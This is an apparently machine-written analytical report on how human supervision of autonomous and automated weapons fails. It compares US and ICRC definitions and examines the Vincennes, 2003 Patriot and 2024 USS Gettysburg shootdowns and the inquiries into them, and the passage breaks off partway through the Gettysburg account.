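# Evidence on human control failures in the use of autonomous weapons

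## What human control of an autonomous weapon means and how it can fail

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, listed some of the older ones in an April 2026 paper: the Phalanx gun that defends ships against missiles, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles, and Harpy-type loitering munitions, which are drones that search or wait over an area and destroy themselves when they strike. Each can fire under set conditions without a person pulling the trigger for every shot.

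Governments and armed forces usually answer concerns about autonomous weapons by pointing to the human supervisors who watch a screen or approve each strike, and who are there to catch the machine's mistakes. This safeguard has an uneven record. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft while crews sat at the consoles. A control failure here means harm that a human supervisor was there to prevent but did not, because the supervisor lacked information, time, means or preparation, or trusted the machine without checking it.

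### Two definitions and one missile

The Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, notes that no international forum has an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. This section compares two definitions because a weapon sometimes counts as autonomous under one but not the other.

The US definition dates from November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A system that an operator can override still counts as autonomous, and the department calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator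 has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot, and steer itself on the last stretch of flight (terminal guidance). The operator must choose the target specifically enough to identify, for example, a particular formation of tanks rather than just a model of tank.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Christian Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, calls this definition similar to the American one, and the two agree for most weapons. The ICRC's wording puts more emphasis on how a strike is triggered. After a person launches the weapon, the weapon itself triggers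 the strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile.

Suppose a crew fires an anti-ship missile at a frigate beyond the horizon. The missile flies to the area, switches on its seeker and homes in on a ship that fits its stored profile. The Department of Defense classes such "lock-on-after-launch" munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen frigate will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. On a plain reading of the ICRC's wording, the same missile is autonomous, because it makes the final match on board after launch, with nobody checking. Even if the missile hits a ferry that has sailed into the seeker's view, the Department's classification still depends on what the crew intended and how it prepared, while the ICRC's depends on what the missile does. Anyone counting accidents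 with autonomous weapons therefore has to decide first whether to include such a strike.

The label also determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets before anyone uses it. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and target equipment rather than people. Air-defence batteries fit this second exemption fairly well. By contrast, Enemark reports that the UK government reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Nobody has built such a system, so the Ministry of Defence could give an assurance that it operated no lethal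 autonomous weapons.

The American definition may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but by early October no reliable report of a new text had appeared, so the 2023 edition is the latest confirmed version. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) argued that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely treat "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" as the same thing.

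### Degrees of human involvement

Most discussion of supervision distinguishes between a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, and a human on the loop, who can stop an attack that will otherwise proceed. The difference matters when the person does nothing, as in the invented case that opens an article by legal scholar Lena Trabucco for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A drone detects enemy fighters in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and its operators receive a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator has neither approved nor refused. The drone fires anyway, and six noncombatants die. The drone would have held fire if it had needed approval, but with a human only on the loop, the strike went ahead because nobody stopped it.

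These phrases are used more loosely in public. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which has no glossary entry for "in the loop" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can fire without further operator input. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon, which is true but is a much weaker assurance than a person approving each attack.

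A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. It is not itself a weapon. The usual American example is Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone footage. Its algorithm identifies possible targets and people decide what to do with them. Not everybody separates the software from the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-run "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the person who launches the attack may matter less than whatever put the target on the list. Keeping the software and the weapon separate clearly helps in studying failures, because it distinguishes cases where nobody decided from cases where somebody did but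 the decision was worth little.

"Meaningful human control" is the proposed standard for that second question. It requires that a person have enough information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. Trabucco traces the phrase to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British nongovernmental organisation, which named three elements. The operator and those who plan the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why something was identified as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The phrase later spread through the treaty talks in Geneva, but the United States prefers its own, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site,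 Australia's coalition partners use three such policy formulations.

Trabucco objects to all three elements. She argues that the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to inform themselves, that requiring a positive action for every attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes after the event, so it has no effect on how the weapon behaves. The second point seems to describe the trade-off correctly, though a supporter of the standard would say that giving up some speed is intended. Her first objection is weaker, because a legal duty to be informed does not ensure that the information reaches the operator's screen, and whether it did is one of the main things an accident investigator wants to know.

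Enemark offers a more detailed test. He considers human control meaningful if it covers the critical functions (selecting a target and firing at it), people can exercise it in time, it does not rest on excessive trust in the machine, the person in control can fairly be blamed, and it is part of the weapon's design. On the design condition, he argues that control is less meaningful when an operator can hand target selection to the machine by flicking a switch, because people under pressure will be tempted to do so.

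### Five ways in which supervision fails

These standards cover most of the ways a supervisor can be present and still fail to prevent harm, since each one describes something that can be missing.

A careful supervisor may reason correctly from false information because a sensor mislabels an object, a data link delivers old positions, or the display draws attention to the wrong thing. In a hypothetical case, a screen shows where a friendly convoy was ten minutes ago, and an officer approves a strike on the stretch of road where the convoy is now. Accurate data can also mislead. Trabucco suggests in her Modern War Institute article that an operator may respond differently to a 95 per cent probability that the target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not, although the two are equivalent.

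A human supervisor may have too little time to intervene. For example, a ship's gun might fire four seconds after the console flags an incoming object, while the watch officer is still reading the alert. Supervising several weapons at once, as in a swarm, makes this worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. The exclusion is understandable, since a ship under missile attack may not have five seconds, but it leaves out the weapons that give supervisors the least time. Supervision can also fail after a long wait. Trabucco notes that a system may sit idle for long periods, and people's attention drifts.

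Some supervisors accept a machine's output unchecked even when they have the time and evidence to question it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its silence, over contrary evidence. For example, an analyst late in a shift might approve a target on the software's score alone, though live video on the next screen shows children in the yard. An operator might also take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. Enemark distinguishes simple complacency from a less obvious route, in which events are so fast and confusing that people feel they have no choice but to trust the output. He calls this trust forced and therefore false. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and claims that automation bias and short decision windows "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". This is an advocate's summary, and determining how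 strong the bias is, and under what conditions, requires experiments.

A supervisor can also see the mistake in time and have no means to intervene. For example, an operator might watch a bus turn into a drone's path and press the abort key, but jamming has cut the radio link. The weapon may also lack an abort function, or may have passed the point where it works. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. It also requires a weapon to break off an attack or obtain further operator input if it cannot complete the attack within the limits its operators intended. That requirement helps only if the weapon can detect that it has left those limits.

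Finally, other people may have set the supervisor up to fail months or years earlier, through training, testing or doctrine. If an army trains a crew on simulations in which every alarm is a real missile, the crew may fire at the first false alarm it meets at the front. The American directive lists what should have happened: realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, certified operators, doctrine that conveys the limits of the weapon's autonomy, and monitoring after fielding for changes that call for new tests. Trabucco makes a similar point by dividing a weapon's life into design, operational planning and the engagement itself. In her drone case, the planner who sent an armed system with that firing rule into that area had much more control over the outcome than an operator with fifteen seconds. An inquiry that blames only the operator has found what Enemark calls a predesignated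 scapegoat, and leaves the actual source of the harm in place.

One accident can involve several of these failures. For example, poor training leads operators to trust the weapon without checking it, and a lack of time makes bad information harder to notice.

### Faults and choices that are not control failures

A mechanical fault can look like a failure of human control even when no supervisor could have prevented the harm. For example, a missile's fin might snap after launch, causing the missile to fall on a farmhouse. The Department of Defense defines "failure" broadly to include malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and decoys, as well as human error and faulty human-machine interaction. That definition suits engineers who want to reduce all unintended attacks, but it is too broad for judging supervision, because a snapped fin is not evidence of whether people can oversee machines. If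 the missile had a working self-destruct command and nobody had taught the crew to use it, the crash would also involve a failure of human control.

In the other case, a commander deliberately sends the weapon without a supervisor. The Harpy can operate this way, flying over a large area within set limits of time and place until it detects an enemy radar signal, then diving into the source without a link to an operator. Enemark objects that it apparently cannot spare people who unexpectedly come close to the radar, and he concludes that the built-in limits do not amount to meaningful human control. That is a serious argument against using such a weapon near civilians. Still, if a passer-by dies, no supervisor has failed, because nobody assigned one, and any review should examine the decision to launch. Armies have a reason to launch weapons without a supervisor, since an enemy who jams communications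 can make a remotely supervised drone useless.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart. When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operators, the loss is a control failure if they had counted on keeping the link, but not if they expected it to drop and had set the drone to attack regardless. Examining the drone may not reveal which they had planned for.

### Four questions for any source

Accounts of these events come from military boards, auditors, journalists, survivors, campaigners and laboratories, and some are better evidence than others. Four questions help to separate the stronger accounts from the weaker ones.

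Investigators can learn different things from console logs, the crew, the software and the training records. Without any of these, they have to infer a decision from its effects. A military that investigates its own crew has the best access but also an interest in the result, so it matters whether a manufacturer, an allied government, a court or the victims' families could see the evidence and dispute the findings.

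The third question is what was published. Outsiders can check the reasoning in a full report, but they have to take a press summary on trust. Secrecy affects the rules as well as the accidents, since the White House memorandum of June 2026 provides for a classified annex. The unnamed official's account to NOTUS does badly on these first three questions. Somebody in the department may well know how operators use its weapons, but readers get only a few sentences, with no supporting records and no named person accountable for them.

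An investigation that relies on one kind of evidence may be unable to separate human, machine and organisational causes. Wreckage can show what a drone carried but seldom what its operator knew. Interviews record what a crew believed, often distorted by hindsight, and do not examine the software. An investigator who has only the console log may see a correct warning followed by a wrong approval and attribute the accident to human error. An investigator who also has the training syllabus may find that the crew did what it had been trained to do.

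## Official inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an air-defence system that had seldom been used in combat. The investigating officers had the recorded data, the crew's testimony and the ship's training history, so they could compare what the system recorded with what the crew believed.

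General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered the inquiry the same day and assigned it to Rear Admiral William Fogarty, his director of policy and plans. Fogarty's team reached Bahrain on 5 July, held formal hearings from 13 to 19 July and reported on 28 July. Crist and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each added a review, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, approved the result on 19 August. The released text is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report.

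The Vincennes inquiry's best evidence came from the ship's magnetic tapes. Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, recovered nearly all of the data. They could follow each aircraft's position, height and identification signals second by second, and could reconstruct most of the crew's button presses. They could not recover what the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer had done at their consoles, an important gap because those three were closest to the decision to fire.

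### How Aegis and its crew divided the work

Aegis found aircraft by radar, gave each one a track number, calculated its course, speed and height, and shared this information with nearby ships over a data link. About once a minute it sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but Mode II is military, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped to use it.

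People still had to decide what an aircraft was. One software rule labeled very fast tracks as assumed enemies, but it applied only from 1,150 knots, about three times the airliner's speed. Crowe noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

Firing a missile from the Vincennes took several people. Only the captain or the tactical action officer could release weapons. After the captain turned a key, an air-warfare coordinator had to select the missile and a missile supervisor had to authorise the launch. The ship had a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to hold fire. So the crew were in the loop, and Aegis, the ship's combat system, enforced the launch sequence. In the last two minutes the missile supervisor asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles, and the system blocked each request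 because the coordinator had not completed his steps. The coordinator, who was inexperienced in the post, kept pressing the wrong buttons when the console prompted him to select a weapon. He pressed the right one three seconds after the captain turned the key.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The cruiser Vincennes was already fighting when Flight 655 took off. Iranian gunboats had shot at its helicopter, and from 10:13 local time the Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, were shelling two groups of boats. At 10:20 a round stuck in the forward gun of the Vincennes, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that its other gun could fire. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the captain, Will Rogers, was running the battle.

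The table compares the tape record in the US Department of Defense report with what crew members announced at the time or recalled afterwards. Times are local and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Height recorded by Aegis | What the crew did, announced or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
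| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The air-warfare adviser reports an F-14 to the task force commander; another officer calls out a possible commercial flight |
| 10:22 | 25 to 20 | 8,400 ft, rising to about 10,000 ft | One operator recalls 12,000 ft at 25 miles, then a descent |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 ft, rising to 12,000 ft | The adviser hears continuous reports of falling height |
| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the key at five seconds past; the identification supervisor recalls 7,800 ft and falling |
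| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The tapes recorded a steady climb and a single IFF code for this aircraft from take-off to impact. The code was a Mode III reply, the kind airliners give.

The false identification began with a standing order that US ships in the Gulf label every track from Iran an assumed enemy, and with the airliner's departure 27 minutes behind schedule. The identification supervisor looked at an airline timetable when the track appeared. About three minutes later he reported a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty traced this report to the way the supervisor's console worked. The console read IFF replies from one chosen area, which followed the selected aircraft only if the operator moved it by hand. The supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric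 conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

Once the crew had heard "F-14", nearly everyone acted on that identification. The adviser told the task force commander that a fighter was closing and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The Vincennes broadcast nine warnings, five of them on a military distress frequency that commercial aircraft did not answer. Fogarty thought that the airline pilots were probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. One officer saw the track climbing slowly, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. He held his fire at 20 miles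 because the ship's sensors had picked up no fighter radar.

In roughly the last half-minute before the decision, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported that the aircraft was descending, although the screen in front of him showed it climbing. He used every gap on the internal circuit to report on the aircraft, and ended up shouting. The adviser had the same figures on his own console but passed the reports to Rogers without checking them. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was still busy with the boats, and Aegis could not show current altitude on the large screens he was watching.

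### Blame on the crew, and none on anybody in particular

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the errors to stress, fixation on a task and "scenario fulfillment", a term the Navy medical experts he consulted used for unconsciously distorting new information to fit a story one is convinced of. Yet he found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American. He thought Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him, and that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a gun battle.

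His superiors assigned blame differently. Crowe held Iran principally responsible. Crist focused on the air-warfare adviser. He thought the adviser's last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and the adviser could have corrected it with a quick look at his console. Crist also recorded an administrative censure, but Carlucci told him to withdraw it, according to a memorandum in another copy of the US Department of Defense report. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon publicly cleared everybody while faulting one officer for inadequate checking.

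The recommendations made after the Vincennes shootdown imply more fault in the ship's equipment than the official verdict does. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing height on the large screens and making the IFF console follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted more "human engineering" of the displays, so that a captain could pick out crucial information without looking back and forth. These changes address the two errors that misled Rogers most. An inquiry that looks only for malfunctions will miss the ways a system can work as designed and still serve its users badly.

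### Disputes over the Navy's account

The reviewers disagreed on whether the errors had changed the outcome. Crowe argued that they probably had not, because an attacker could have used a civil IFF code or none, hidden in an airway, and attacked from the airliner's true altitude. In his view, an aircraft that came from a military airfield, headed for a ship in combat and ignored its warnings would have remained a possible enemy whatever the screens showed. Fogarty's remark about relying on Aegis data and Crist's criticism of the adviser both suggest that the errors did change the outcome.

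Crowe's argument has some merit, but it is a weaker defense of the Navy than it appears. If accurate data could not have saved the airliner, the explanation must be the earlier instruction to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy and the way commanders ran operations beneath a busy air route. Crist ordered a correction to that instruction in a short list of follow-up actions at the end of his review. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

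The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly tracked the same aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civil code. Two of them recalled taking it for a regular airliner, which sailors called the "Haj" flight, but the officer they said they told did not remember this. The frigate's commanding officer judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it emitted no fighter radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. His decision was easier than that of Rogers, who was in the middle of a gunfight when the aircraft flew straight towards his ship. Crowe held that, given what Rogers believed, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". The Sides commander's judgement still makes that view harder to accept, because Rogers's belief was itself the error.

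The false report of a descent remains unexplained. Crowe called it the most puzzling mistake of all. Fogarty suggested that the cause was stress, or that the petty officer had confused altitude with distance, which was falling. Fogarty's timeline raises another possibility, that the crew may have read data from a different aircraft. The Vincennes first listed the airliner on the data link as track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the Sides was using. At 10:21 a British ship, HMS Manchester, transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a minute later an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots and the airliner at about 380, but members of the crew remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450.

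Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not account for the reuse of 4474. Rogers or his adviser may have typed in the old number and seen data for the strike aircraft. This is only a conjecture, since a single reading cannot show whether that aircraft was descending. It cannot be excluded, however, because the console data are missing and the tapes would not show which number was typed.

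Fogarty recorded that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement, although its radio warnings described it as operating in international waters. President Reagan's statement that day, in the Reagan Library (1988), had already called the shooting a proper defensive action. Fogarty's finding complicates Crowe's claim that Iran caused the accident by starting the fight. It does not by itself prove a breach of orders, since the rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into territorial waters while the threat remained imminent. The argument continued outside the Navy for years. The reading list in US Deadly Events' *USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655* includes "Sea of Lies", a 1992 Newsweek article by John Barry and Roger Charles.

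Three of the five kinds of control failure fit this case. Rogers acted on false information, most of which came from his crew rather than his sensors. He had little time, about three minutes and 40 seconds from learning of the aircraft to deciding to fire, with less than a minute at the end. Earlier decisions by Rogers and others also contributed. Weeks before the shootdown, he had moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat beside him, which left the coordinator's post to an inexperienced officer and removed a second check on the reports.

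Automation bias does not fit the Vincennes shootdown well, because the crew mostly trusted one another over correct machine data. The exception was the misplaced IFF reading, a machine output that they accepted too readily.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

In Iraq in 2003, the error originated in the weapon system. The US Army's Patriot classifies the objects its radar tracks and shows the crew a symbol for each. It identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

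Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

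The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board attributed the shootdown in large part to Patriot's classification criteria. Programmers had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

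IFF should have caught the mistake. The battery could in principle recognise a coalition aircraft by either of two codes, the encrypted Mode 4 or the unencrypted Mode 1. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but the aircraft had an IFF fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches, but the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. Every coalition aircraft in Iraq was using Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed IFF, but pilots had to know about the failure to use them.

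The Tornado shootdown was almost the reverse of the Vincennes case. The airliner's transponder replied correctly, but an operator attributed another aircraft's reply to it. The Tornado sent no reply, and both the Patriot software and the crew treated this as a sign of a missile. A missing reply is weak evidence, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is just as likely to send none as an enemy is.

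The Board listed "autonomous" operation of the battery among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. The separation may also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

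It is less clear how much of the firing was automated. Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves each engagement, or an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Ministry did not publish which mode the battery was in. According to its account, the crew launched the missile after having about a minute to decide, which suggests that a person approved the shot. But a crew supervising an automatic engagement would have had the same minute to stop it.

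The crew had a minute to decide, which is long compared with many air-defence decisions, and waiting might have prevented the shootdown. The Board found that the Tornado's flight path was about to change, after which the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". That is good advice against a real anti-radiation missile, because a crew that waits may lose its radar and perhaps be killed. The training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared crews to spot false alarms.

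The crew had false information, little time and misleading training. The evidence that automation bias also contributed is weaker than it looks. Army instructors had taught the crew to trust the machine, but automation bias means going along with a machine despite contrary evidence, and the crew had almost none. The symbol, the approach and the missing reply were all consistent with one another. The crew could have held fire, so the problem was not a lack of means to intervene. The people who wrote the criteria and sent the battery to war before its communications equipment contributed more to the result than the crew did.

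### The F/A-18 and the F-16

Patriot crews were involved in two more friendly-fire incidents during the invasion. In April 2003 a battery shot down a US F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the other incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US F-16, and the F-16's pilot attacked the system's radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* described both incidents in covering a report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary.

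The F/A-18 was misidentified, which makes its shootdown a failure of information. This does not establish whether the Patriot crew had time to question the identification or reason to doubt it, which one would need to know before blaming them for trusting the system.

The F-16 incident is harder to classify because the pilot fired, and the people at risk were on the ground beside the Patriot system. The system's mistake gave him false information about his own danger, and he acted on it quickly. A count of aircraft shot down by Patriot would omit the incident, even though it began with the same kind of misidentification as the other two.

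### The British Board and the Defense Science Board

The RAF Board set out to explain the loss of one aircraft, while the Pentagon asked its advisers to assess the whole Patriot system in the Iraq war, including logistics, doctrine, training and equipment, and the causes of every friendly-fire incident. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) names Bill Delaney and retired Marine general Mike Williams as co-chairs of this task force. One of its two sponsors was the acting under secretary responsible for buying weapons, so the panel was outside the Army's chain of command but within the department that had bought Patriot.

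The British had unusually good access for a foreign service. They held the Tornado's wreckage and accident data recorder, took statements from British and American witnesses, and shared information with parallel US Army investigations. The Ministry of Defence acknowledged that the Board could not have formed such an accurate picture without American co-operation. This means that the British learned about the battery's side of the accident largely from what the Americans were willing to share.

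The Defense Science Board (2005) issued a public summary in January 2005. According to SpaceNews, its main criticisms were that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that combat identification performed poorly, and that the forces could not combine data from Patriot radars and other sensors. The panel wanted soldiers to play a greater part in choosing targets. It used "autonomy" to mean how much of the work the software did instead of soldiers. The British summary also criticised "autonomous" operation, but it used the word to describe a battery without proper links to headquarters.

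The British and American inquiries both found that identification had failed and that crews could not draw on the wider air picture. The British looked more closely at faults on their own side, including the Tornado's IFF, misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without it, and a return route planned without regard to the Patriots' likely arcs of fire. The American panel looked further back. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reported that the panel called the problem behind the incidents "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled by the continued lack of a robust fix. If the department knew of the weakness and left it in place, the most important failure was again one of preparation. A board examining a single accident would have had trouble showing this, because doing so requires a history of earlier warnings.

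The panel still judged Patriot a substantial success. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reported that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. This is good evidence about how Patriot performs against missiles, but weak evidence about the danger to friendly aircraft, which should be measured against the number of those aircraft that came within view of a Patriot radar.

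Neither body published its full evidence. The British text is a non-technical summary that the Directorate of Air Staff prepares for Parliament after a serious accident, as the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* explains. It sets out five of the Board's 12 recommendations and contains no console data. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister's statement to Parliament, repeats the Board's conclusion that no single cause was to blame. The full American report is classified. Outsiders can follow the reasoning of both bodies but cannot check it against the evidence. They can largely do so for the Vincennes, because the Fogarty report includes a detailed timeline, although crew names and parts of the rules of engagement are blacked out.

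### Where a service's own interest matters

A military that investigates itself can get evidence that nobody else could, and the Vincennes tapes are the clearest case. Several crew members sincerely but wrongly remembered the aircraft descending, and the ship's message that evening repeated the error, giving a height of 7,800 feet and a speed of 445 knots. One air controller also remembered 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, an honest inquiry that heard these witnesses would probably have concluded that Flight 655 had dived towards the ship.

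Investigators still needed testimony to explain the decision, because the tapes show when Rogers turned the key but not what he was thinking. He had intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend on his mind, and he believed airliners always kept to the centre line of their route. Flight 655 was a little over three miles off the centre, in an airway 20 miles wide. The medical evidence is weaker because the psychiatrist and physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the hearings had closed, so "scenario fulfillment" became part of the official explanation without anyone questioning them at the hearings.

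When a military service has an interest in the outcome of an inquiry, that interest usually affects its conclusions more than the facts it reports. Findings that embarrass the investigators' own side deserve extra weight. The RAF could have blamed the Americans for the whole loss, but its Board reported a faulty British transponder and misleading British instructions. Fogarty disclosed that the crew's accounts contradicted the tapes and that the ship had entered Iranian waters. His judgements that everybody had acted reasonably need more caution, because he served on the staff of the command conducting the operation and was reviewing, among other decisions, the task force commander's agreement to fire.

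Independent scrutiny can come from a second reviewer or from the other side in an incident. The Defense Science Board gave a second opinion on Patriot from outside the Army, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Army's inspector general was also studying the system. Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown had little input from the Iranian side. Iran held any wreckage or flight recorder that had been recovered, and the Americans requested them through diplomatic channels but did not get them in time. Fogarty did use Iran's technical report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, to establish the airliner's flight and IFF code. But all four parties to his hearings were American officers, so no one acting for Iran or the passengers could question the crew.

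## Official inquiries into air-defence accidents since 2007

On the night of 21 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from the Harry S. Truman, an aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Gettysburg then fired at a second Super Hornet, narrowly missing it, and targeted a third. The cruiser carried Aegis, like the Vincennes in 1988, and its crew mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, as the Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado in 2003.

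The Navy released a 152-page investigation report on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times describe the report's contents in the most detail.

### Two missiles in two minutes

The Gettysburg was the strike group's air-defence commander. That evening the Truman launched the group's first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. A US official told The War Zone that the group shot down two drones and two missiles (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). Commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships.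 The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern.

The defending jets then received orders to return to the carrier. At the time, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch was changing in the Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. A helicopter was landing on deck, which required the ship to reduce its main radar coverage. The ship's IFF equipment was malfunctioning, as was the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead. Air Force Times reported that people on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. When two more aircraft appeared on the screens as "unknown", the crew took them for cruise missiles.

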